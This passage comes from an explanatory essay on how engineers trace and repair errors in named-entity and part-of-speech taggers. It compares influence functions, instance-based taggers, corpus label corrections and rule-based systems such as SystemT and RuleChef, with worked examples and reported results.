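An influence function replaces the retraining with an estimate. Instead of deleting example $k$, we give it a tiny extra weight $\varepsilon$ and work out how far the model's weights would move. The new weights $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimise $\bar L(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z_k,\theta)$, and at a minimum the slope is zero:

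$$\nabla\bar L(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Since $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the new weights differ from the old ones by a small amount $\delta$, and a straight-line approximation gives

$$\nabla\bar L(\hat\theta)+H\delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta)\approx 0$$

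$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope changes as each weight changes. The first term is zero because the old weights already minimised the average loss. Solving for $\delta$ gives $\delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta)$. To get the effect on the test sentence, we multiply $\delta$ by that sentence's own gradient and divide by $\varepsilon$:

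$$I(z,z_k)=-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta)$$

Deleting the example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/N$, so the predicted change in the test loss after deletion is $-I/N$.

The formula can be illustrated with an invented model that has one weight. The weight is the model's prediction of some quantity, and the loss is half the squared error. Ten training values have an average of 5, so the prediction is 5, but one of the ten is a mistyped 14. In the test case the true value is 3, which makes the loss 2. The gradients are 5 − 3 = 2 for the test case and 5 − 14 = −9 for the mistyped value, and $H$ is 1. The influence is therefore 18, and deleting the mistyped value should change the loss by −18/10 = −1.8. Retraining without that value gives a prediction of 4 and a loss of 0.5, so the actual change is −1.5, which has the same sign as the estimate and is roughly the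 same size.

The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single lowest point. A CRF with a penalty on the squares of its weights meets that condition, but a transformer doesn't.

### Narrowing the estimate to one label

A sentence about football may contain a dozen correct labels and one wrong one, so influence measured for whole sentences is too coarse to single out the wrong label. Jain and colleagues' segment influence measures how the labels on one stretch of a training sentence affect the tagger's prediction for one stretch of a test sentence. For the "Manchester United" error, an engineer can use it to look for the labelled training tokens, not just the sentences, that made the tagger more likely to choose "location".

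To delete the labels on a segment, they keep the words and all the other labels, and let the model add up the probabilities of every labelling that could fill the gap. The rules of probability then give

$$-\log p(\mathbf{y}_{\text{rest}}\mid\mathbf{x})=-\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})-C,\qquad C=-\log p(\mathbf{y}_{\text{seg}}\mid\mathbf{y}_{\text{rest}},\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{y}_{\text{seg}}$ is the labels on the segment and $\mathbf{y}_{\text{rest}}$ is all the others. $C$ is the segment's conditional loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the segment's labels when it knows the rest. Deleting the segment's labels simply subtracts $C$ from the training loss. The influence formula keeps its form, with the gradients of the two segments' conditional losses in place of the gradients for whole sentences.

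In a tagger with a CRF on top of a transformer, this has a simple reading for single tokens. Take only the weights that turn a token's vector into label scores, and leave out the Hessian. The influence of training token $k$ on a test token then reduces to

$$I\approx-(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{e}_k)(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}_k)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{h}_k$ are the two tokens' vectors from the network. The error vectors $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{e}_k$ hold, for each label, 1 or 0 for the reference answer minus the probability the tagger gave. Suppose the tagger gives "Manchester" a probability of 0.8 for location and 0.2 for organisation, which is the right answer. Its error is +0.8 on organisation and −0.8 on location. A similar training token has the wrong label "location", to which the tagger gives 0.9, with 0.1 for organisation. That token's error is +0.1 on location and −0.1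 on organisation. The product of the errors is −0.16, so the influence is positive, and more weight on that training label would make the correct answer less likely.

The same formula gives a training example an influence of 0 if the tagger fits its label perfectly, because the error there is 0. The formula can therefore miss the source of a recurring error, since a thousand well-learned examples may have caused it together even though each has an influence close to 0.

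Jain and colleagues needed these shortcuts because the full calculation is infeasible. Their transformer has 123 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. They therefore used only the weights of the label-scoring layer and the table of transitions between labels. A Hessian for those alone would have been manageable, at about 49 million entries. They still left it out, because earlier work on whole examples had found that omitting the Hessian hardly changed which examples ranked highest.

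They also restricted the search to single training tokens. With a BERT-sized model and nine labels, each gradient takes 27 kilobytes. Storing one for every segment in the CoNLL-2003 training set would take about 240 gigabytes, compared with 9 gigabytes for every token. Each gradient is the product of two much shorter vectors, so storing those instead cuts the space by a factor of about nine.

### Does influence find the right examples?

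Jain and colleagues first compared their estimate with the results of actual retraining. They trained a small linear tagger on 1,000 examples, using word vectors and simple features such as capitalisation. For each of 20 tokens that it mislabelled, they found the 20 most influential training tokens. They removed the labels of these 400 tokens one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.89. They think the remaining gap came from numerical problems in inverting the Hessian.

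This is good evidence for the full formula on a linear model, but not for the transformer version, which leaves out the Hessian and nearly all the weights. Nobody compared that version with retraining in these experiments, so the case for it depends on whether it finds training examples that the researchers already knew to be responsible.

In one such test, researchers inserted an artificial marker into 10% of the training examples, and the tagger learned to label whatever followed it as a person. For test sentences with the marker, the training token with the most segment influence was always next to a marker. Whole-example influence ranked an example containing the marker first only 26.3% of the time. But a much simpler nearest-neighbour search, which finds the training tokens whose vectors are most similar to the test token's, also succeeded.

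A more realistic test used abstracts of clinical trials, in which the tagger has to mark the treatment. The crowd workers who labelled the training abstracts included the dose in the treatment only some of the time, while the medical professionals who labelled the test abstracts always left it out. When the tagger wrongly included a dose, Jain and colleagues looked at the training example that most supported the correct label and the one that most opposed it. If the first left a dose out and the second included one, an engineer could see that the training labels were inconsistent.

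| Method | Conflict visible in the two examples | Conflict visible in the two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-example influence | 35.4% | not applicable |
| Segment influence | 97.9% | 85.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.5% | 83.3% |

All of these percentages are multiples of 1/48, so the sample was probably 48 tokens, and the difference between 85.4% and 83.3% is a single token. The researchers helped the nearest-neighbour search by telling it to fetch the most similar token with the same label and the most similar one with a different label, as someone who already suspected an inconsistency would do. Without that instruction, its counterpart to an opposing example was the least similar token in the training data, which was never a dose. Influence can therefore raise the suspicion of an inconsistency, which nearest-neighbour search can then confirm with little computation.

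Influence is less useful for finding careless mistakes. Jain and colleagues added two kinds of error to a cleaned version of CoNLL-2003. In 20 of its 105 football reports, they changed the label on city names in club names from organisation to location. In 100 other documents, they replaced every entity's label with a random one. They then used each method to rank the training documents by how suspicious they looked, giving the influence methods ten correctly labelled football reports to work from. Influence was much better than simple scores at finding the altered football reports, but slightly worse at finding the random errors. For random errors, an engineer does better to check the training data in order of loss, starting with the highest. Whole-example influence also did almost as well as segment influence on the football reports, so the narrower method isn't always worth using.

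These experiments show that the method can lead an engineer to a plausible cause, but none of them tested whether correcting the labels removed the tagger's errors.

### Taggers that answer by comparison

Another option is to build the link to training examples into the tagger. Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Based Learning of Span Representations*, did this for NER. Their model looks at every possible span of words in a sentence, turns it into a vector, and compares it with labelled spans from the training data. The probability that span $i$ gets label $y$ is

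$$P(y\mid s_i)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j=y}e^{\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j}}{\sum_{j}e^{\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the vector of the new span, $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the vector of training span $j$, and $y_j$ is the label of that training span. Each training span votes for its own label, and the more similar it is to the new span, the more its vote counts. To save time, the model compares spans only with those in the 50 training sentences that most resemble the new one.

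On CoNLL-2003, this model had an average F1 of 90.73, compared with 90.68 for an ordinary classifier on the same network. With vectors from BERT, both scored 90.48. Making predictions traceable to training examples did not reduce accuracy here, although both models scored a few points below the strongest taggers.

The model calculates its label from these votes, whereas influence functions estimate what would happen after retraining. When the model labelled "Air France" a location, Ouchi and colleagues could list the closest training spans, which were "Colombia", "Scotland", "Nigeria", "Gaza" and "Romania". The model had evidently treated "Air France" as a country name.

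However, all five of those training labels are correct, so there is nothing to relabel. The error comes from the vectors, which put an airline among countries, and the list of neighbours doesn't explain how the network produced those vectors. An engineer could add more airlines to the training data, but would have to retrain the network to find out whether the vector for "Air France" moves away from the countries.

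### When the labels are wrong

Tracing works best when there is a bad label to find, and well-known corpora contain many. For *CrossWeigh* (2019), five trained annotators corrected mistakes in 186 sentences of the CoNLL-2003 test set, or 5.38%. In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (2020), Reiss, Xu and colleagues also checked the training data. They found 1,320 wrong labels among 35,089, including 421 among the 5,648 in the test set. A tagger with an F1 of 93, among the best at the time, makes roughly 400 errors on that test set, which is about the number of wrong labels it contained.

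To find possible errors in the corpus, Reiss and colleagues looked for labels on which many taggers agreed with one another but not with the corpus. They used weak taggers because one that matches the corpus closely also reproduces its mistakes. The method flagged 3,182 labels. People checked these by hand and found that only 850, or 27%, were wrong, so automatically changing every flagged label would have damaged far more labels than it repaired. The checkers also noticed another 470 mistakes nearby.

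When Reiss and colleagues corrected the test set without retraining the taggers, the best F1 fell from 0.932 to 0.927, whereas Rueda and colleagues' corrections had raised scores by two to three points. The score probably fell because Reiss and colleagues also changed some labelling conventions. In fixture lists such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", the original annotators had consistently labelled the second team a location in both the training and test data. Rueda and colleagues counted 41 such cases in the test set. A tagger that has learned this convention loses points when only the test labels change. After Reiss and colleagues retrained three modern taggers on the corrected corpus, all three scored higher than they had originally.

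People who correct corpora also disagree about what is correct. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) calls many of Reiss and colleagues' changes "fundamentally incorrect" and treats the *CrossWeigh* version as the truth. When Rueda and colleagues compared the versions, they accepted 60 of Reiss and colleagues' 68 repairs to tokens and sentence breaks, but adopted their label in only 4.86% of disagreements. On the 276 tokens where *CrossWeigh* differed from ReCoNLL, a smaller set of corrections, Rueda and colleagues sided with *CrossWeigh* on 69%, with ReCoNLL on 27%, and with neither on the rest. Jain and colleagues' test on real CoNLL-2003 errors, in which influence and simple loss scores both worked well, used Reiss and colleagues' disputed list as the answer key.

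Rücker and Akbik (2023) tried to give each label in *CleanCoNLL* a reason that people could check. They linked names to Wikipedia pages wherever they could and derived the label from the page. For instance, the original corpus labels "William Hill" as a person in a sentence where the name links to the betting company, so the label should be organisation.

They then looked for remaining mistakes with a method that keeps a tagger from memorising names. They divided all the names in the corpus into 20 groups, trained a tagger on the sentences that contained none of the names in one group, and had it label the rest. In the first round, people reviewed 1,020 disagreements and changed 521 labels. By the end, the project had changed 7.0% of the labels in the corpus.

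Rücker and Akbik examined a sample of 100 errors by the same type of tagger on each version of the corpus. On the original, 47% of the supposed errors were correct predictions that the reference labels contradicted, compared with 31% on Reiss and colleagues' version and 6% on CleanCoNLL. An engineer who traces errors from the original corpus will therefore be looking for the cause of a correct prediction almost half the time. Rücker and Akbik also did much of the annotation themselves, so their judgments may have favoured CleanCoNLL, but the 47% fits well with what Rueda and colleagues found when they rescored three strong taggers.

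Some labels in the cleaned corpus are still as debatable as the one on "Japan" was in earlier versions. The corpus guidelines classify airports as organisations, so the correct label for "Atlanta" in "the flight to Atlanta" is organisation, though a reader might well take it for a place.

Part-of-speech tagging has the same problem. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Manning sorted 100 errors that a strong tagger had made on newspaper text into classes, counting each unclear case as half an error in each of two classes.

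| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word never had this tag in training | 4.5% | "slash" as a noun |
| Word not in the training data | 4.5% | "substandard" |
| Tagger could plausibly get it right | 16.0% | "overnight" as an adverb |
| Needs grammar or meaning beyond nearby words | 19.5% | "set" as present or past tense |
| Right answer is unclear | 12.0% | "discontinued" as adjective or verb |
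| Annotators were inconsistent | 28.0% | "the '30s" as a number or a noun |
| Reference label is plainly wrong | 15.5% | "hit" in "got hit" |

Only some of these errors can be usefully traced to the training data. Annotators had tagged expressions like "the '30s" as numbers about as often as plural nouns, so a search for influential examples should reveal the conflict, as it did with drug doses. The error with "slash" is more like the one with "Air France", because the training examples are correct but incomplete. For "They set up absurd situations", a tagger needs context from earlier sentences to determine whether the writer means the past or the present, and changing the training labels won't provide that context.

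Manning then corrected the corpus with a couple of hundred hand-written rules. The corpus also contained a grammatical analysis of each sentence, made with more care than the tags, and the rules used it to work out what a word's tag should have been. One rule, for "that" and a few similar words, matched 285 times. The results on held-out text were:

| Training labels | Test labels | Words correct | Sentences entirely correct |
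|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.28% | 56.79% |
| Original | Corrected | 97.38% | 57.95% |
| Corrected | Original | 97.21% | 55.87% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 97.75% | 62.66% |

Correcting only the training labels lowered the score slightly, because the test labels still had the old mistakes and the tagger no longer imitated them. Someone who relied on that score would conclude that a good repair had failed. The full gain appeared only after Manning corrected both sets of labels.

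### Repairing the tagger

Research on how people can use explanations to repair models has mostly dealt with tasks other than tagging. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumorn and Toni (2021) reviewed methods in which a person gives feedback on an explanation of a model's behaviour and the system uses that feedback to update the model. Of the 15 studies they selected, nearly all dealt with classifying whole texts, a few with answering questions or comparing pairs of sentences, and none with sequence tagging. One reason may be that ordinary people can easily say which words matter to the topic of an email, while judging part-of-speech tags takes some knowledge of grammar.

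Their main example is a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a classifier had to identify the topics of posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection drawn from internet discussion groups. The posts contain many accidental clues. For example, some punctuation marks are more common in one group because of its posters' writing habits. A classifier that uses these clues may do well on posts from the same collection and badly elsewhere.

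To repair the classifier, the researchers first used LIME to show which words had most affected its answers on ten posts. Crowd workers then marked the words that shouldn't have mattered, and the researchers removed those words from the training texts and retrained the classifier. They repeated this for three rounds, and after each one the classifier did better on text from outside the collection.

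The method works for accidental clues in topic classification because a post about religion is still about religion without its odd punctuation. It would be harder to use on a tagger. In the "Manchester United" error, the misleading word, "Manchester", is also part of the name the tagger has to find. Deleting it from the training text would remove the example that needs a better label, so an engineer would have to correct the label and retrain.

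The influence formula helps explain why such a correction can affect unrelated predictions. Changing a label shifts the weights by $\delta$, and the tagger uses the same weights for every sentence. The loss on another sentence $z$ therefore changes by about $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}\delta$. This product is zero only if the loss on $z$ doesn't depend on the weights that moved, or if the effects of the individual weight changes cancel out.

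Correcting training labels can fix one error and cause another. Suppose a tagger gives each word its most frequent training label, and "Manchester" occurs ten times in the training data, six times as a location and four times as part of an organisation. Two of the location labels are mistakes inside "Manchester United". Correcting them leaves four location labels and six organisation labels, so the tagger now labels every "Manchester" an organisation. It gets the club right but gets "rain in Manchester" wrong, even though both corrections were right. A tagger that also uses context would have a better chance of separating the two cases, but its weights are also shared across occurrences.

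Retraining also introduces chance variation. Rücker and Akbik trained one of their transformer taggers three times on the original CoNLL-2003 data, changing only the random starting point, and the F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.27. That is a net difference of around 15 entities on that test set, and more individual labels may have changed, since gains and losses cancel out in F1. To know whether a correction caused a small change, an engineer has to train several times with the old labels and several times with the new ones.

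*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) describes a sensible repair that had mixed results. The tool lets people mark words that a text classifier should ignore, then retrains the classifier with a penalty for relying on them. In one experiment, the task was to recognise hate speech, and the words to ignore were names of groups, such as "muslims", which classifiers often treat as signs of hate in themselves. The researchers simulated the human feedback with a list of such words. They applied the penalty to examples the classifier had got right, to those it had got wrong, or to both. The table shows accuracy on text from the same source as the training data and on three outside collections.

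| Examples with the penalty | Same source | HatEval | Gab | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Correctly classified | 89.2 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| Wrongly classified | 88.9 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| All | 90.0 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |

Applying the penalty to correctly classified examples raised accuracy on HatEval and lowered it on Gab. Applying it to wrongly classified examples did the reverse, even though the diagnosis and the list of words were the same. A team that tested on only one of these collections could easily have picked a version that lowered accuracy on another.

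Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also warn that improving individual predictions can make the model worse overall. Engineers have little evidence to help them choose a safer method. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) found almost no studies that compared ways of turning human feedback into model changes.

After correcting the labels of football clubs in a tagger's training data, a developer should run the old and new taggers on the same held-out text and compare their output entity by entity, counting both the errors fixed and the errors introduced. The comparison has to include place names and company names as well as football clubs, because retraining can change their labels too. A written exception for "Manchester United" can directly change labels only in texts that contain those words.

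## Why are rules said to be easier to trace and fix?

Retraining a tagger can change any of its predictions, while editing a rule changes the output only where that rule matches or where other rules use its result. In 2013, Chiticariu and colleagues argued that this kind of control makes rules a better fit for business than statistical models.

### The argument from business

Chiticariu and colleagues were writing about information extraction, which means pulling structured facts out of text and includes NER. Researchers score these systems on a fixed set of labelled examples, but a business may have no fixed definition to label by. Even "product" and "revenue" mean different things at different companies, and requirements change. For example, an application may need people's full names without the salutation. Chiticariu and colleagues write that a developer can make this change in a rule-based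 system by removing a few rules, while a statistical model has to be completely retrained.

The job may be harder than that example suggests. RuleChef, a system by Kovács and colleagues in which a language model writes the rules, has one rule that finds names by looking for "Mr", "Mrs", "Dr" or "Justice" before a capital letter. The rule was right for 93% of its 69 matches on held-out text. Deleting it would lose the names along with the titles, so a developer would have to rewrite it to look for the title but leave it out of the result. That is still much less work than retraining. However, someone with a statistical tagger could add a single rule that cuts the title off every name the tagger finds, so the example supports a hybrid about as well as it supports a system made only of rules.

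Newer neural extractors also weaken the argument that rules are easier to fix. GLiNER2, which Kovács and colleagues used for comparison, takes a description of the wanted entity types along with the text, so a developer can ask for a new type without retraining.

Chiticariu and colleagues also point out that some errors matter more than others. In legal discovery, where lawyers search a company's documents for evidence, finding executives' names is much more important than finding other people's, but F1 weights them all equally. Extraction is also usually one step in a larger process. A company that measures opinions of its products may care less about the number of errors than about whether they bias the average.

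This is a good criticism of F1, but statistical taggers can also be trained to treat some errors as worse than others. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Longformer to mask personal details in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. When they made a missed token count ten times as much in training as a needlessly masked one, recall on their development documents rose from 0.860 to 0.935 and precision fell from 0.925 to 0.795. The change required another training run and applied to all identifiers alike, whereas a developer with a list of a company's executives could write a rule for those names alone.

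Chiticariu and colleagues argue that researchers complain about the tedium of writing rules but forget the work that machine learning requires: defining the problem mathematically, choosing a model, designing features and collecting labelled text. They add that even workers with postgraduate degrees "routinely fail" at these steps, but give no figures. Transformers have since automated most of the feature design. The claim that rules run faster has held up better. The RuleChef rules took 0.6 milliseconds per text, compared with 190 for GLiNER2.

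The claim about tracing has much less support. It is one of five advantages of rules in a table that Chiticariu and colleagues compiled from eight earlier publications. They didn't measure how long engineers took to find the cause of an error in either kind of system, or how often repairs worked.

### What the survey counted

They did measure how common rules were, by classifying 177 research papers on entity extraction from three leading conferences between 2003 and 2012. In 2013, they also looked at products from 54 vendors and found enough information to classify 41.

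| | Rules only | Hybrid | Machine learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 3.5% | 21% | 75% |
| Products, all vendors | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| Products, large vendors | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Large vendors here are public companies, and private companies with more than $100 million in revenue. Hybrids made up almost the same share of papers as of products, although Chiticariu and colleagues emphasise the gap between research and industry. Hybrid papers may have been undercounted, because researchers often disguised their rules with names such as "dependency restrictions" or "seed dictionaries".

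The survey shows that vendors sold rule-based products, but not why. A vendor might keep such a product because it is easy to debug, or because it is ten years old and has customers. The classification relied on analysts' reports and the vendors' own literature, and it counted each product equally, whether it had a handful of users or millions.

All three authors worked at IBM, which sold rule-based extraction. Three of the 41 products were IBM's, and the paper names IBM among the large vendors that relied completely on rules. In *SystemT*, an April talk about IBM's rule engine, Li (2013) said that the engine shipped in more than ten IBM products, including Lotus Notes. This doesn't make the claim about tracing false, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond an entry in a table. Some of the best evidence comes from the same group's technical work on SystemT.

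### How a rule engine keeps a record

Developers write SystemT rules in a language similar to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Database researchers already had methods for tracing a row in a result back through the operations that produced it. They call this history the row's provenance. Chiticariu, Liu and Reiss (2013), in *Automatic refinement of information extraction rules*, an IBM patent with a filing date of May 2010, apply the idea to rules. Four of their example rules find people and their phone numbers:

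1. A pattern finds phone numbers of the form 555-7789.
2. A list finds common first names.
3. A filter drops a first name if a street abbreviation follows it, as in "James St."
4. A pairing rule joins each remaining name to any phone number that follows within 60 characters.

If a text gives Anna's number and then James's, the pairing rule may also join Anna to James's number. The engine gives every intermediate result an identifier and stores the inputs that produced it. An engineer can then trace the wrong pair back to the pairing rule, from there to the phone pattern and the street filter, and from the filter to the entry "anna" in the list of names.

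The algorithm in the patent also works back through the record to find possible repairs, listing every step at which removing one intermediate result would eliminate the wrong pair. This example has seven such steps, because some rules involve more than one operation. The engineer still has to turn one of them into a change to a rule, such as deleting "anna" from the list or shortening the permitted distance from 60 characters to 50. Deleting "anna" would also remove every correct match for that name. The number of possible changes also grows quickly with the length of the list. If one entry in a list of 1,000 names is at fault, $2^{999}$ sets of entries include it, and deleting any of these sets would remove the error.

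The program therefore considers only a few of the best changes at each step. It uses the stored record to work out how many wrong and right results each change would remove from a set of labelled documents, then ranks the changes by these counts and by how much each would complicate the rules. This is an advantage over influence functions, which only give estimates, because a rule engine records which rules it applied.

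Engineers don't need rules to find out which component produced an error. *PROBER* (2010) presents a debugger that links each output record of an extraction pipeline to the inputs that affected it. It works on pipelines made of "black-box" components, one of which could be a statistical tagger. Rules help engineers work out why the component made the error, because they can read the pattern that matched.

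### From the cause to a repair

*The SystemT IDE* (Chiticariu, Chu and colleagues, 2011) demonstrated a debugging tool built on these records, using emails from the energy company Enron. In one email, a basic set of rules mistook "Morgan Stanley, fax: 205-4493" for a person with a phone number. The tool displayed the history of this result as a diagram, which showed that the error came from a rule that looks up complete names in a list. The list contained the bank's name, and deleting that entry would remove the error.

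Many errors can be fixed in several ways. If separate lists of first names and surnames had produced the same mistake with "Morgan Stanley", the developer could delete "Morgan" from the first list or "Stanley" from the second, but either change would miss some real people with that name. The developer could also add a list of organisations and drop any person who matches it. The IBM team says developers usually choose by "trial and error".

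The patent reports a test of the automatic suggestions. The program started with a basic set of 14 rules for people's names and made five changes, each time choosing the one that most improved F1 on the training documents. The scores below are for separate test documents.

| Test documents | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 47.9 → 73.7 | 33.5 → 72.7 | 84.0 → 74.7 |
| News and broadcasts | 35.8 → 57.6 | 33.6 → 71.3 | 37.1 → 34.1 |

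For every 100 real names in the Enron emails, false positives fell from about 167 to 28, while the number of real names found fell from 84 to 75. Chiticariu, Liu and Reiss call the loss of recall marginal. That may be fair for searching email, but in de-identification it would expose nine more names in every hundred.

They also gave two professional rule developers an hour to improve the rules for the Enron emails, allowing them only the kinds of change the program could make. The developers reported spending between 3 and 15 minutes on each change. One of them made nine changes and raised F1 from 49.8 to 79.4. The first change, which dropped any candidate name inside a longer one, raised F1 to 68.0 by itself. The program took about two minutes to produce its first list of suggestions, which had that change at the top and included almost all the others.

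This is good evidence that specialists can quickly improve rules that start out rough. It doesn't show that rules are easier to repair than a statistical tagger, because nobody repaired one.

Even the specialists made a change that lowered the score. Both dropped candidate person names that overlapped with organisation names, much like the third repair for "Morgan Stanley". For the developer whose results appear in the patent, this raised precision from 73.5 to 74.1 but lowered recall from 84.1 to 82.5 and F1 from 78.4 to 78.0. The rule was easy to read and had a sensible purpose, but the developer could only discover the slight net loss by testing it on labelled text.

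### When rules interact

So far, an engineer could reasonably blame each error on a rule or a list entry. In larger systems, rules that are individually reasonable can produce a mistake together. *SystemT* (Chiticariu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with the text "Tomorrow, we will meet Mark Scott, Howard Smith and". It uses a small set of rules written in CPSL, an older rule language that works in phases. The first phase marks words as first names or surnames, and the second combines them into names of people.

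"Scott" is in both name lists. CPSL allows only one match at each starting point, and when two rules match equally long stretches of text, the one with the higher priority wins. Both rules here have the same priority, so the one that comes earlier in the file wins, which is the rule for first names. The second phase therefore gets two first names, "Mark" and "Scott", and no rule joins two first names. The system finds three people, "Mark", "Scott" and "Howard Smith", instead of two.

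A record of the rules that fired would show that "Scott" correctly matched the list of first names. But the error occurred because the engine discarded the surname match for "Scott", due to the order of two rules in a file. Swapping the rules wouldn't help, because another first name in the sentence, evidently "Howard", is also in the list of surnames. The engine would then mark both "Howard" and "Smith" as surnames, and no rule joins two surnames.

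In another example from the same paper, a list of people in an Enron document begins with a surname alone, "Skilling", followed by a comma and someone called Cindy. A rule for names in the form "Smith, Howard" matches "Skilling, Cindy" and treats two people as one. Because CPSL works from left to right, this match also prevents the correct match that begins at "Cindy". SystemT keeps overlapping matches until a rule removes them, so its developers could write a rule that discards any surname-first match that overlaps with an ordinary full name.

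This repairs the list and makes the policy explicit instead of leaving it to the engine's reading order. But the new rule can cause errors. If a document puts the surname first, as in "Smith, Howard Scott", then "Howard Scott" looks like an ordinary full name, so the rule would discard the match for "Smith, Howard" and leave the wrong person in the list.

The IBM team's library needed more than 300 rules to match people with phone numbers. *The SystemT IDE* describes finding the causes of mistakes among hundreds of interacting rules as "far from trivial". Rules still have an advantage over learned weights, because an engineer can follow the interaction one step at a time and get the same result on every run. Tracing an interaction takes longer than finding a single bad rule, and it requires a tool that records discarded matches as well as successful ones.

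### Rules that don't exist

A provenance record begins with an output, so it can't explain an entity that the system missed. The "Morgan Stanley" error also illustrates this problem. Besides mistaking a bank for a person, the system mistook a fax number for a phone number. The record leads to the phone pattern, which matched a string of digits as its author intended, but the system lacked a rule to exclude fax numbers.

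In the same set of emails, the system missed the number in "Call Emma, x33650" because it had no pattern for extension numbers. The debugging tool helps with such gaps by grouping words that often appear near correct or incorrect results. It found "fax" and "telefax" near many incorrect results, and it used the phrase "call at" to find extension numbers that the rules had missed. A different tool, described in *Extreme Extraction* (2015), suggests new rules based on similar words and on what the existing rules have found. Both tools help people search for missing rules, but neither traces an error to its cause. They look for patterns across many examples, as Fu and colleagues did when they grouped a statistical tagger's errors by the properties of the entities.

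The patent's automatic repairs were also limited to changes that remove results. The inventors explain that developers usually start with rules that find too much and then make them stricter. Liu, Chiticariu and colleagues (2010) describe the method's aim as increasing precision. The method therefore applies to false positives, and developers have to find missed entities by other means.

A missing rule can leave people identifiable. Pilán and colleagues tested Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines templates with statistical NER, on court decisions. It found about 71% of all the details that needed masking, but fully masked only 46% of the direct identifiers, such as full names and case numbers, each of which can identify a person on its own. It missed every case number. Anyone can look up a case number and find out who brought the case, so masking the name may achieve nothing if the number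 is still visible.

An engineer who notices this gap can diagnose it quickly by checking Presidio's list of supported entity types, and a pattern for case numbers would probably fix most of it. But the gap is hard to notice because no rule fires, nothing appears in the log, and the overall recall looks acceptable. A general neural tagger fully masked 94% of the direct identifiers in the same documents, partly by luck, because it treated case numbers as ordinary numbers. Pilán and colleagues point out that it would have failed if the case numbers had contained letters.

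### Three sentences of feedback

RuleChef tests more directly whether people can trace and fix faulty rules. Kovács and colleagues had a language model write patterns for eight types of personal detail in the same court decisions. The patterns then ran without the model. Learning them took about 12 minutes and fewer than 20 calls to the model.

The system needs a policy for overlaps, as the older rule languages did. When two rules disagree about a span, the one with the higher priority wins, and if the priorities are equal, the system prefers the rule that was more precise on held-out text. A rule with very few matches could look precise by chance, so the system uses a cautious estimate known as the Wilson lower bound:

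$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the rule's matches that were right, $n$ is the number of matches, and $z$ determines how cautious the estimate is. With the common choice of $z = 1.96$, a rule that was right in 2 out of 2 matches gets 0.34, while one that was right in 95 out of 100 gets 0.89.

The rule for quantities was right on both of its held-out matches, but it mistook case numbers such as 1432/03 for fractions, and the F1 for quantities on the test texts was only 5.7. The rule for case numbers contributed to the problem because it required "no." in front of the number, so the quantity rule could match case numbers written without it.

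Kovács and colleagues read the rules and chose three faults to repair: the quantity rule, the missed case numbers, and a rule for people's initials that also matched ordinary abbreviations. They wrote one sentence of feedback on each, such as never to treat numbers like 1432/03 as quantities. The language model then revised the rules in 92 seconds.

| Type | Feedback given | F1 before | F1 after | Change |
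|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 | +29.8 |
| Case numbers and other codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 | +3.4 |
| People | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 | +0.6 |
| Dates and times | No | 85.1 | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 | −2.7 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded scores and reflect a single round of repair. When Kovács and colleagues repeated some of their experiments, F1 varied by about 3 points, even for types with regular formats. The gain on quantities is far larger than that variation, so this repair clearly worked. The gain on codes is about as large as the variation, and the gain on people is much smaller.

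The small gain on people shows that a fault can be easy to find without being important. On the held-out text, the rule for initials had only 17 matches, of which about 6 were right. Fixing it could remove a few false names, but it couldn't do much about the other names the system got wrong. The successful repair to quantities removed the most obvious fault, but the output for that type was still not good, with an F1 of 35.6.

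The loss on demographic details, such as nationality and profession, is harder to interpret. Fixed patterns give the same output every time, so the revised rules did do worse on these test texts. But a single round can't show whether another revision would do the same harm. The language model could rewrite, add or delete rules, and a revised rule can also win an overlap it used to lose. Kovács and colleagues don't explain which of these happened, and they give no before-and-after scores for organisations, places or miscellaneous details. A person who edited only the quantity pattern by hand would have had fewer side effects to worry about.

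Another of their experiments shows why changes to the rules need to be checked. The language model's first rules scored 74.2 on types with regular formats, such as dates and codes, and 7.4 on types that depend on meaning, such as people and organisations. The model then revised the rules after seeing examples of their failures. Without a check on held-out text, the score on types that depend on meaning rose to 38.2, but the score on regular formats fell to 63.2. When the system accepted only revisions that passed the check, the scores rose to 44.4 on types that depend on meaning and 83.5 on regular formats. The unchecked revisions broke rules that had worked, even though every version consisted of patterns that people could read.

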